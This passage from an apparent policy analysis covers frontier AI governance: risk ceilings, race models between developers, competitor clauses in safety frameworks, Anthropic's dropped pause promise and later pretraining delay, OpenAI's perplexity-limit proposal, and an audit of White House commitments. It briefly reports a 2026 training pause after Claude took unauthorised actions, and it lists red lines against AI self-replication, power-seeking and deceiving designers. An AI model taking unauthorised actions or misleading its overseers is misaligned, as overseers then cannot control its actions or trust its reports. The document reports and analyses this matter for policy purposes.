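The outcome under the fourth rule depends on what counts as proof. A clean record would not be enough. As a rule of thumb, *n* years without a catastrophe justify 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*, so the developer would need 60,000 such years to show that the risk is under 0.5 in 10,000. The evidence therefore has to come from tests, and from arguments about what attackers could do and what would stop them. The developer might satisfy the rule after adding safeguards if a well-made argument counts as proof, but it probably has to wait if only a mathematical proof counts, however low its risk estimate is.

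Real developers can't estimate risk nearly this precisely. A realistic estimate of the model's risk might range from 0.1 to 10 in 10,000. The low end is well below the ceiling, and the high end is twenty times the ceiling. With this much uncertainty, it is important to decide in advance who has to prove what.

### The baseline for marginal risk

The marginal test has a further problem when many developers use it. If they release ten more models, each adding a risk of 0.1 in 10,000, every model passes, but the total risk rises from 0.9 to 1.9 in 10,000. Similarly, if several companies sell similar models, each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would barely reduce the danger, though withdrawing all of them would remove most of it.

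One remedy is to measure added risk against a fixed year. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI similarly uses the tools of 2021 for comparison. If the rivals' models in the invented example all came out after the chosen year, the baseline includes none of the new model's risk, and the developer has to count the full 1.0.

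A frozen baseline gets less realistic every year, and a developer may eventually have to guard against help that anyone can get from a free download. But it prevents a slow build-up of risk that no single release accounts for. It is best suited to deciding when a model needs safeguards, while a comparison with what is currently available is more useful for predicting what one release would change.

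Anthropic's definition also depends heavily on the word "unavoidably". One company acting alone cannot avoid the risk a rival creates, but governments could reduce it by law, and the companies could perhaps reduce it by agreement. Anthropic's duty to report what it did to encourage regulation suggests that the company recognises this.

### Whether anyone says how to measure benefit

Weighing progress against risk requires some way to measure benefit, and the documents provide little guidance on this. The governments of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The first principle is that those who build and use AI should seek good outcomes for people and the planet, including inclusion, well-being and environmental protection. The principles contain no unit or method for comparing these benefits with a risk.

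The most detailed attempt is the Technical Report on beneficial AI systems that ISO/IEC published in September 2025. It is partly a response to fear of the technology. Its introduction gives as a reason for writing it the need to prevent an "unjustified negative societal attitude" towards AI by setting out benefits clearly and comparing them with costs and risks. It offers a formula:

value = benefit − cost

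The document concedes that benefits and costs often have no common unit. For example, it is hard to compare the cultural benefit of preserving a nearly lost language with the cost of developing, running and storing the model that does it. The document therefore lists components instead of seeking a single figure: functional, personal, societal, cultural, intellectual, economic, environmental and social. The list helps a developer remember benefits it might have missed, but not decide whether they outweigh a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe.

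The report's examples suggest that benefits are easiest to measure for narrow tools. One system scans wind turbine blades and flags less than a fifth of each blade for human inspection, so an inspector gets through four or five blades a day instead of one. In a contest to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, a pathologist had an error rate of 3.4%, which fell to 0.52% when the winning team combined the pathologist's predictions with those of its system. The benefits of a general-purpose model are harder to measure because it has thousands of uses, most of which its developer never sees.

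In the report, the customer also carries out the formal cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to adopt a system. The producer may study the wider effects beforehand, but the report places the assessment of the impact on outsiders after customers have begun using the system. That order is reasonable for a blade scanner but much less reasonable for a model that could help start an epidemic.

For harms that are hard to measure, the drafters suggest giving some of them "a high or prohibitive cost", so that they cancel the benefits and the system no longer counts as beneficial. A prohibitive cost is presented as part of a balance but works as a ceiling, because no benefit can outweigh it. A developer could combine the two rules by applying the ceiling to catastrophes and weighing other harms against benefits.

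In its 2025 Action Plan, the US government told NIST to lead work on national AI standards in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture, and to measure how much AI raises productivity "at realistic tasks" there. The results would help estimate AI's benefits, but productivity is only one kind of benefit, and a developer could not tell from a figure for AI in general what its next model adds.

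### Those who put progress first

In 2024 governments seemed to be moving towards common limits on AI risk. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries agreed at the Seoul summit to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons. The Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’* lists five themes for the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. It also reports that President Macron announced nearly €109 billion of private investment the day before the summit began.

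JD Vance, the US vice president, told the meeting that he had not come to discuss AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praises the speech and describes it as rejecting rules based on the precautionary principle, under which a new technology must be shown to be safe first. R Street prefers "permissionless innovation", in which people may try new things unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. This reverses the burden of proof in the Future of Life Institute's standards.

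The companies' promises remained in place despite the change of mood. Their safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit, and the UK government's page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more companies had joined by 7 February, four days before Vance spoke.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, turned the same priorities into policy. Its summary begins by describing a race for "global dominance" that will bring "a new era of human flourishing" if America wins. The plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and tells agencies to find and revise rules that unnecessarily hinder it. It also seeks a "try-first" culture in industry, because it regards slow adoption, more than a shortage of good models, as the main obstacle to AI's benefits.

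The plan is less one-sided than these phrases suggest. It calls for a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, because nobody can use a system for national defence if its behaviour is hard to predict. It also lists a lack of clear risk standards among the causes of slow adoption in healthcare. On this view, safety work is worth funding because it makes AI more useful, but that is a weaker reason to study dangers that customers don't care about.

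The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* found the plan's attention to safety surprisingly strong. It was more critical of the claim that AI's promise is America's "to seize, or to lose", since people all over the world have benefited from electricity and the internet, which their countries did not lead in developing. If that is right, a country that lost some of its lead in AI would give up fewer benefits than the plan implies. The newsletter accepted that there are reasons to worry about Chinese dominance, but these concern international power.

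A stronger argument for speed is that, if AI can find treatments sooner, some patients will die waiting for them during each month a developer spends on further checks. These deaths are easier to overlook than an accident because nobody can identify the patients whom earlier treatment would have saved.

For the invented model, the case for delay depends heavily on how the developer counts benefits and risks. Suppose that six more months of work would cut the model's risk by 60%, from 1.0 to 0.4 in 10,000, which is under the ceiling. If the model saves 500 lives a year, the delay means 250 fewer lives saved, but the lower risk then prevents 600 expected deaths a year, which makes up for the loss within about five months of release. If the developer counts only what the model adds, the delay means 25 fewer lives saved and the safeguards prevent 60 expected deaths a year, so making up the loss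 again takes about five months. But a developer that counts the full benefit and only the added risk will compare a loss of 250 lives with 60 deaths prevented a year, and conclude that making up the loss takes more than four years, by which time it will probably have replaced the model.

### Those who put caution first

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose first meeting proposed the one-third share for safety research, agreed on a set of "red lines" in Beijing in March 2024. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. Nor should any system carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about its ability to cross the other lines. These limits on what a system can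 or will do contain no exception for very useful systems.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, applies the fourth rule to a whole technology. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Company frameworks have no equivalent to the second condition. Developers would need public support even to build a superintelligence that experts considered safe, which makes sense if the objection is partly to a few companies deciding for everyone. The statement doesn't specify how to measure either condition.

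The Future of Life Institute's standards of February 2025 are more specific, and the institute wants governments to make them law. The standards place a system in a tier according to how many of three traits it is strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| Tier | Example or description | Needed before release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing |
| 1 | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Safety audit by national authorities |
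| 2 | OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model of the time | Approved estimate that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | AGI, strong in all three | Formal proof of controllability and other properties |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or very fast computing in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

The standards therefore set a ceiling in Tier 2 and require proof in Tier 3. The Institute compares Tier 2 to the standard for American nuclear power stations, which it says must show a yearly risk of meltdown below one in a million. The hypothetical model's risk would be a hundred times that limit.

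Under the Institute's definitions, a system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps without significant human oversight. Today's leading agents probably meet that description, and they are also general and expert. If so, the standards would keep them off the market until somebody proved them controllable. Nobody has a method for proving this about a large neural network. The Institute hopes that AI will instead write conventional programs that embody what the network learned and come with proofs. Such a proof would be valuable but only as good as its specification, and "controllable" is very hard to specify for a system that acts in the open world.

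In response to the argument about delay, the Institute says people can have nearly all of AI's benefits without AGI. It says controllable systems built for particular problems, which it calls "Tool AI", could save millions of lives a year on the roads and improve cancer diagnosis. AlphaFold is a good example of what such systems can achieve. But the Institute supports its much bigger claim, that they can provide "almost all" of the benefits, with examples rather than an estimate.

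### Institutions and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capability to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace at which society changes. They question the assumption that the models' capability will decide what happens, which is shared by chief executives who expect a century of progress in a few years and critics who want to slow the models down. Two of them had already described AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

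This weakens the argument that delay causes deaths. A new drug has to go through years of clinical trials, so a model that arrives six months later does not necessarily delay a treatment by six months. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators can make trials faster, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations. They also criticize people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A government might get more benefit from AI sooner by reforming such institutions than by speeding up the next model.

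On risk, the documents predict that very capable models will be widely available whatever any one developer does. They therefore call for a range of defences, of which aligning the models is only one, and describe resilience as the most neglected. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm, for example through faster vaccine production or better-protected computer networks.

In the invented example, withholding the new model lowers the world's yearly risk from 1.0 to 0.9 in 10,000. A defence that stopped half of all attacks, whichever model the attackers used, would lower it to 0.5. That is five times the reduction, and nobody would lose the use of a model. The defence would also bring the new model's own risk down to exactly the ceiling.

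That comparison somewhat overstates the value of resilience. Better vaccines and networks defend against misuse, but may do less against a capable model that acts against its operators. They also take years to build, and most of the work falls to governments, hospitals and network owners. None of the four rules requires a developer to pay for any of this work, even when its own model makes the work necessary.

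## Whether one developer can hold back while rivals advance

A developer that keeps to a limit on risk may have to withhold a model while its rivals keep selling theirs. Critics of the companies argue that a duty is worthless if it lapses whenever a rival ignores it, because every developer can cite a rival as an excuse. The companies usually answer that a developer that stops alone hands the lead to whichever developer is least careful, which makes nobody safer.

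Employees of the companies describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI progress may soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They said that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing all frontier developers together, but did not ask their own employers to slow down first.

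### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers are racing to build a valuable system, and each can either take care or rush. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one rushes, it has a 90% chance of finishing first. The winner's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins everybody if the winner took care, and a 40% chance if it rushed. A developer gets 100 points if it finishes first and its system causes no catastrophe, and nothing otherwise.

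| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 45 points each; 10% chance of catastrophe | A 9, B 54; 37% chance |
| **A rushes** | A 54, B 9; 37% chance | 30 points each; 40% chance |

The 45, for example, is half the prize multiplied by the 90% chance that the system is safe. A scores more by rushing whatever B does: 54 rather than 45 if B is careful, and 30 rather than 9 if B rushes. B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 30 points each, although each would have got 45 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The example supports the companies' point about stopping alone, because if B is going to rush anyway, A's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 40% to 37%, and A loses most of its chance of winning.

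Slightly different numbers change the advice. If a rushed system had a 55% chance of causing a catastrophe, a developer that rushed against a careful rival would score 40.5, less than the 45 it would get by being careful too. The advice also changes at the original odds if each developer values a rival's safe success at 50 points instead of zero. Two careful developers then score 67.5 each, while one that rushes against a careful rival scores 58.5.

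In both variants, each developer does best by being careful if the other is careful and rushing if the other rushes. This is called an assurance game. Each developer needs good evidence of what the other is doing, but no one needs to punish them for rushing. Inspectors might therefore solve much of the problem, whereas a company that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma should ask for laws.

### "Racing to the precipice"

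Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman extended this kind of analysis to any number of teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2013. In their model, the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

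A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, while a team with *e* = 0 values it as much as its own.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. It depends on the number of teams, *n*, and on what they know:

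- If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*ne*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*ne* − *e* + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the leading team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the team in second place.

In each case *s* cannot exceed 1. The average risk of disaster for *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1 is as follows.

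| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because the leader is likely to have a rival close behind. But when enmity is very low and teams know only their own capability, an extra team can reduce the risk slightly, because the winner tends to be more capable and can take more precautions without losing its lead.

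In the model, teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, all choose the same moderate level of safety. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, because it can win only by cutting precautions. A leader that learns a rival is close has to cut precautions to stay ahead. The three researchers were surprised to find that, at every setting of the model, the race is safest when teams have none of this information. Knowing everyone's capability isn't always more dangerous than knowing only one's own.

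Later researchers have mostly questioned the model's assumptions. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield pointed out that companies also answer to customers, courts and regulators, who can make unsafe products unprofitable. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain from shared success, and lose little if a partner cheats. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could itself encourage governments and companies to take more risks. The model also includes only one race, so no team can build a reputation or respond to what a rival did in an earlier one.

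The result about information is easy to misapply because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how capable their rivals are but never receive evidence of how careful those rivals are being. In an assurance game, evidence that one side is being careful gives the other a reason to be careful too. The result is therefore a reason for caution about publishing capability scores, but it has little bearing on whether rival companies should let inspectors check their safeguards.

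### Three kinds of competitor clause

Several companies' safety frameworks include competitor clauses, which let a developer change its duties according to what other developers do. The details of these clauses matter more than whether a framework has one.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

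In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind described its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that society is safe only if all the relevant developers provide similar protection. It said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) connects the company's own plans with its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to stay in line with the recommendations where it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". It also commits to delay development and deployment if it has a significant lead and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone.

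| Company | Duty when rivals' conduct is unknown | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its full required safeguards | Proof that a rival has released a comparable model with weaker safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Whether other developers adopt similar protections |
| Anthropic | Its own plans, but not the stricter recommendations | Confidence that rivals follow the recommendations, or a significant lead |

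A developer rarely knows what its rivals are doing in private, so the most important part of each clause is probably what it requires during that uncertainty. OpenAI must confirm a rival's release before it can lower its safeguards, so they stay in place until then. Under Anthropic's clause, the stricter recommendations have no force while the company is uncertain. However, OpenAI's clause sets no minimum level of safeguards. If the least careful developer has almost none, OpenAI could in principle reduce its own to slightly more than that, provided it still judged that the overall risk would hardly rise.

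Anthropic's promise about a lead closely matches the third equilibrium in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader takes as much care as its lead allows. The promise makes good use of any lead the company has, but it offers the least protection when a race is close, which is when the model predicts the most danger. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is ahead.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

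Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained the clearest promise to stop that any frontier developer had made. GovAI notes that the company would pause both development and deployment if its protections were not ready for the next level. The May 2025 version still had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling".

Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. The 2023 text allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could do so only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, a footnote added a broader exception: if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, since the extra risk from its models would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press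 the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise altogether. It explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but the result is one that none of them wants. The total risk depends on all developers. If one paused to add protections while the rest continued with weak ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.

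Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Withdrawing a promise openly, before it becomes hard to keep, is more honest than breaking it under pressure. But Anthropic had no example of a lone pause making things worse, so it gave up a known protection because of a forecast.

The forecast also leaves out how rivals might react. In the two-developer example, A's restraint achieves little if B will rush regardless. But if B would be careful as long as A was, A's announcement that it may not hold back gives B a reason to rush. Anthropic's explanation contains no evidence about which case describes the frontier developers.

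Anthropic replaced the pause with a public roadmap of safety goals, commitments that depend on what competitors do, and a risk report on its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also argued that the industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties, rather than developers, decided which safety arguments were adequate. It suggested that standards bodies and auditors might do this through voluntary schemes until a country passes a law requiring it.

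Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by describing what he had wanted such policies to achieve. If many developers adopt a protection, or agree that it is important, governments can more easily require it. He hoped that voluntary practices would become a minimum for regulation if political support was strong, and thought they might be the best available if it was weak. A practice can influence a law without "commitments being ironclad", even if the company that started it was free to stop.

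Karnofsky's argument works well for filters and security measures, which other companies can copy and regulators can inspect. It is less convincing for a pause. Unlike filters, which a company uses every day, a promise to pause has no visible effect until the company has to keep it. Until then, its value depends entirely on whether other people believe the company will keep it.

*The Voluntary Brake*, a critical essay, argues that Anthropic kept its safety governance but gave up the "unilateral hard-stop model" that had distinguished it from other companies, and that its commitments now depend more directly on what rivals do.

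### The threshold and the share sale

The new policy had its first serious test in the autumn of 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the company's filing for the sale. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it stated that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, and it removed a sentence saying that no current model exceeded that threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

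Anthropic's plans at that threshold consist of research, monitoring and reporting, so crossing it did not require the company to stop anything. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications". Under the 2023 design, it would have had to pause unless it could show that the safeguards for the new level were ready. Critics could therefore cite a real case of a developer reaching one of its own most serious thresholds and carrying on.

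Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a statement that the Future of Life Institute published on 18 November, on the eve of Anthropic's flotation. The statement condemns Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself and calls for limits on the company's political influence. Its signatories include the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, and the AI company co-founders Igor Babuschkin of xAI and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was the company's competitive advantage. Tegmark is the only source for the claim about investors, which concerns private conversations.

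The Center for AI Safety led another statement the same day. *AISN #86*, from the centre's own newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people have signed it, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a first sale of shares.

### What Anthropic delayed

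On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back after all, though news reports differed on what it was holding back. Eadicicco described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. According to the passage of Amodei's essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had delayed an earlier stage, the pretraining of its next model, "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The two descriptions are compatible, since a company can't release a model it has not trained, but a delay in pretraining is narrower than a halt to all advanced releases.

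Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for outputs that score well. The delay applied only to the pretraining of one future model. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers could still use all of Anthropic's existing models. Research and development continued, and the announcement did not stop Anthropic from training its existing models further or using them for its own research.

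Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company had made it to hold itself to a higher standard. In the summer, by contrast, Anthropic paused some training after its models had taken unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

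*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. But the passage on the delay contains no test that the company must pass before it starts, and the decision is still Anthropic's to make. Anthropic also did not write the delay into its policy, which it has not revised since July.

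Anthropic took two other steps that may matter more. It was moving over 100 technical staff from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had moved in recent months. It also said it would try a 14-day waiting period before using a significantly more capable new model to help develop later ones. Amodei wants a law to set this period at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

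Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated what each measure would achieve. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives the median results from the group's model.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated; about 4 weeks until nearly all office work is |
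| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months; about 3.5–5 months |

A six-week delay can set Anthropic back only a few days because research continues in the meantime. By January, its researchers should have better methods and be able to train a better model than they could have in November. A waiting period, by contrast, slows the research itself. These figures come from an uncertain model of unprecedented events, and Lifland thinks the first figure is somewhat too low. But the ranking of the measures makes sense.

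Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lead is three months long, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. The delay is some evidence for the critics, because it shows that a company with close rivals can hold back without a law or an agreement. Investors did not punish Anthropic at first. Its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to other parts of the essay.

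The companies' argument also has some support, because Amodei weighed the delay against how close his rivals were, which suggests that competition limited its length. He still rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. We can learn little from a six-week delay about what would happen if a careful developer stopped for two years.

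Amodei also gave a reason for holding back even when rivals may not. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is workable, attracts staff because of it, and so pushes competitors to adopt it. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He admits to a tension in this strategy, because he thinks a leading company has more influence but also speeds up everyone else.

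In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic encourages two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade-off if even the best company's safety practices are far from adequate. Amodei accepts that the strategy also works to some extent for a company that isn't in front, so Mowshowitz sees less reason for Anthropic to lead.

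### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI had been moving in a similar direction since September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea of "pacing" AI development. He expected a greater focus on safety to have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that their essay names no outside body that could verify such a pause.

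Both companies had held back for a time without waiting for a binding agreement. That looks more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. But rivals cannot respond to a pause while it is happening if the company reveals it only two months later.

OpenAI had also proposed a way for companies to stop at the same point. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested "common limits" based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Developers would agree not to cross a first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

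Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options a model is, in effect, choosing between when it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, so lower is better:

perplexity = e^loss

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of around 0.76, or a perplexity of about 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be.

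A shared limit would suit the two-developer problem well, because each company would give up its lead only if its rivals did too. But such a limit is hard to measure. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would appear to be in Pachocki's danger zone and the first far from it.

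Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He objected that each company tests its models on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. He also warned that companies would respond to a cap on pretraining with more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference came entirely from training after pretraining, the stage that Pachocki's measure covers.

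Companies could partly fix the measurement problem by testing on the same text and counting the loss per character. This would not fix the reinforcement learning problem, which is presumably why Pachocki wrote of perplexity "and other measurements". In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover judged that a limit on perplexity would be good, but less so than other ways of slowing development. They thought developers could game it, though less easily than a rule that lets each company write its own safety argument.

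Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this kind of information makes a race more dangerous. Evaluators working inside several companies, an idea Kaplan's post also raised, could avoid some of this danger by confirming that a rival had really stopped without publicly revealing how advanced its models were.

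Placing evaluators inside American companies would still not cover Chinese developers. Amodei puts the best American models no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in most cases, and has called for coordination with China alongside continued limits on chip exports. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing their lead. A country that paused on those terms would risk a lead of perhaps a year, while a single company has a lead of only a few months to risk.

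## Whether developers do what they have signed

Rivals can match a developer's restraint only if they can verify it, which is difficult. The public has the same difficulty with every other promise a developer makes. Most audits so far have compared promises with what companies publish about themselves. Since 2025 Anthropic has also let outside reviewers see some of its internal evidence.

### Scoring the White House commitments

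The most detailed audit, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments they made to the White House. Seven of the companies signed in July 2023, eight joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The commitments don't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers turned phrases from the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, between two and seven for each commitment. For the commitment on outside reporting of flaws, for example, they asked whether the company offers bounties or prizes to people who find unsafe behaviour, and whether its existing bug bounty programme covers AI systems. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence; press reports and leaks did not count.

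Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363 (75.6%). They would have agreed about half the time by chance if each had awarded points in about 53% of cases, the rate in the final scores, so the scoring involved a good deal of judgement. The whole group settled the other 117 cases by discussion and attributed most of the disagreements to vague commitments and uneven detail in company documents.

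On average, companies scored 53%, or 16 of 30 points. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. Average scores on individual commitments varied just as widely.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
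| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top figure is inflated because companies whose models produce no audio or images automatically got full marks. The eight companies whose models do produce them averaged 83.9%.

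The bottom row has two figures because the study's summary gives 17% and its detailed results give 22.9%. The difference is exactly what full marks for one company would add. In the detailed results, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, got all three points by default because it was not known to develop frontier models, but the summary counts it among eleven companies with zero. Seven of Palantir's fourteen points overall came from defaults of this kind.

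On either figure, most companies published almost nothing about how they protect their weights, though they may do more than they disclose. Amazon, for instance, got no point for detecting insider threats because the researchers found no evidence specific to its Nova models, but a company that runs data centres for much of the world probably has such a programme. Companies have a good reason to keep security details from thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

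The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74.4% in the audit, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. About 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups come from two of the points for sharing information, which membership was usually enough to earn. The members are also mostly large companies that publish a lot, and publishing raises a company's score.

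A company could earn a high score even if the promise did not change its conduct. All sixteen companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, but Wang and colleagues note that companies already have a market incentive to do this. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children by taking part in a task force, and the evidence cited for this dates from 2019, four years before the company signed. The study measures whether companies' conduct fits their promises. It cannot show that the promises caused that conduct, because nobody can observe what Salesforce would have done without signing.

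### The commitment to research

The seventh of the eight commitments, on research into societal risks, is the closest to the idea that developers should do more safety research. The researchers divided it into four questions.

| Question | Companies that got the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Does the company advance AI safety research? | 12 |
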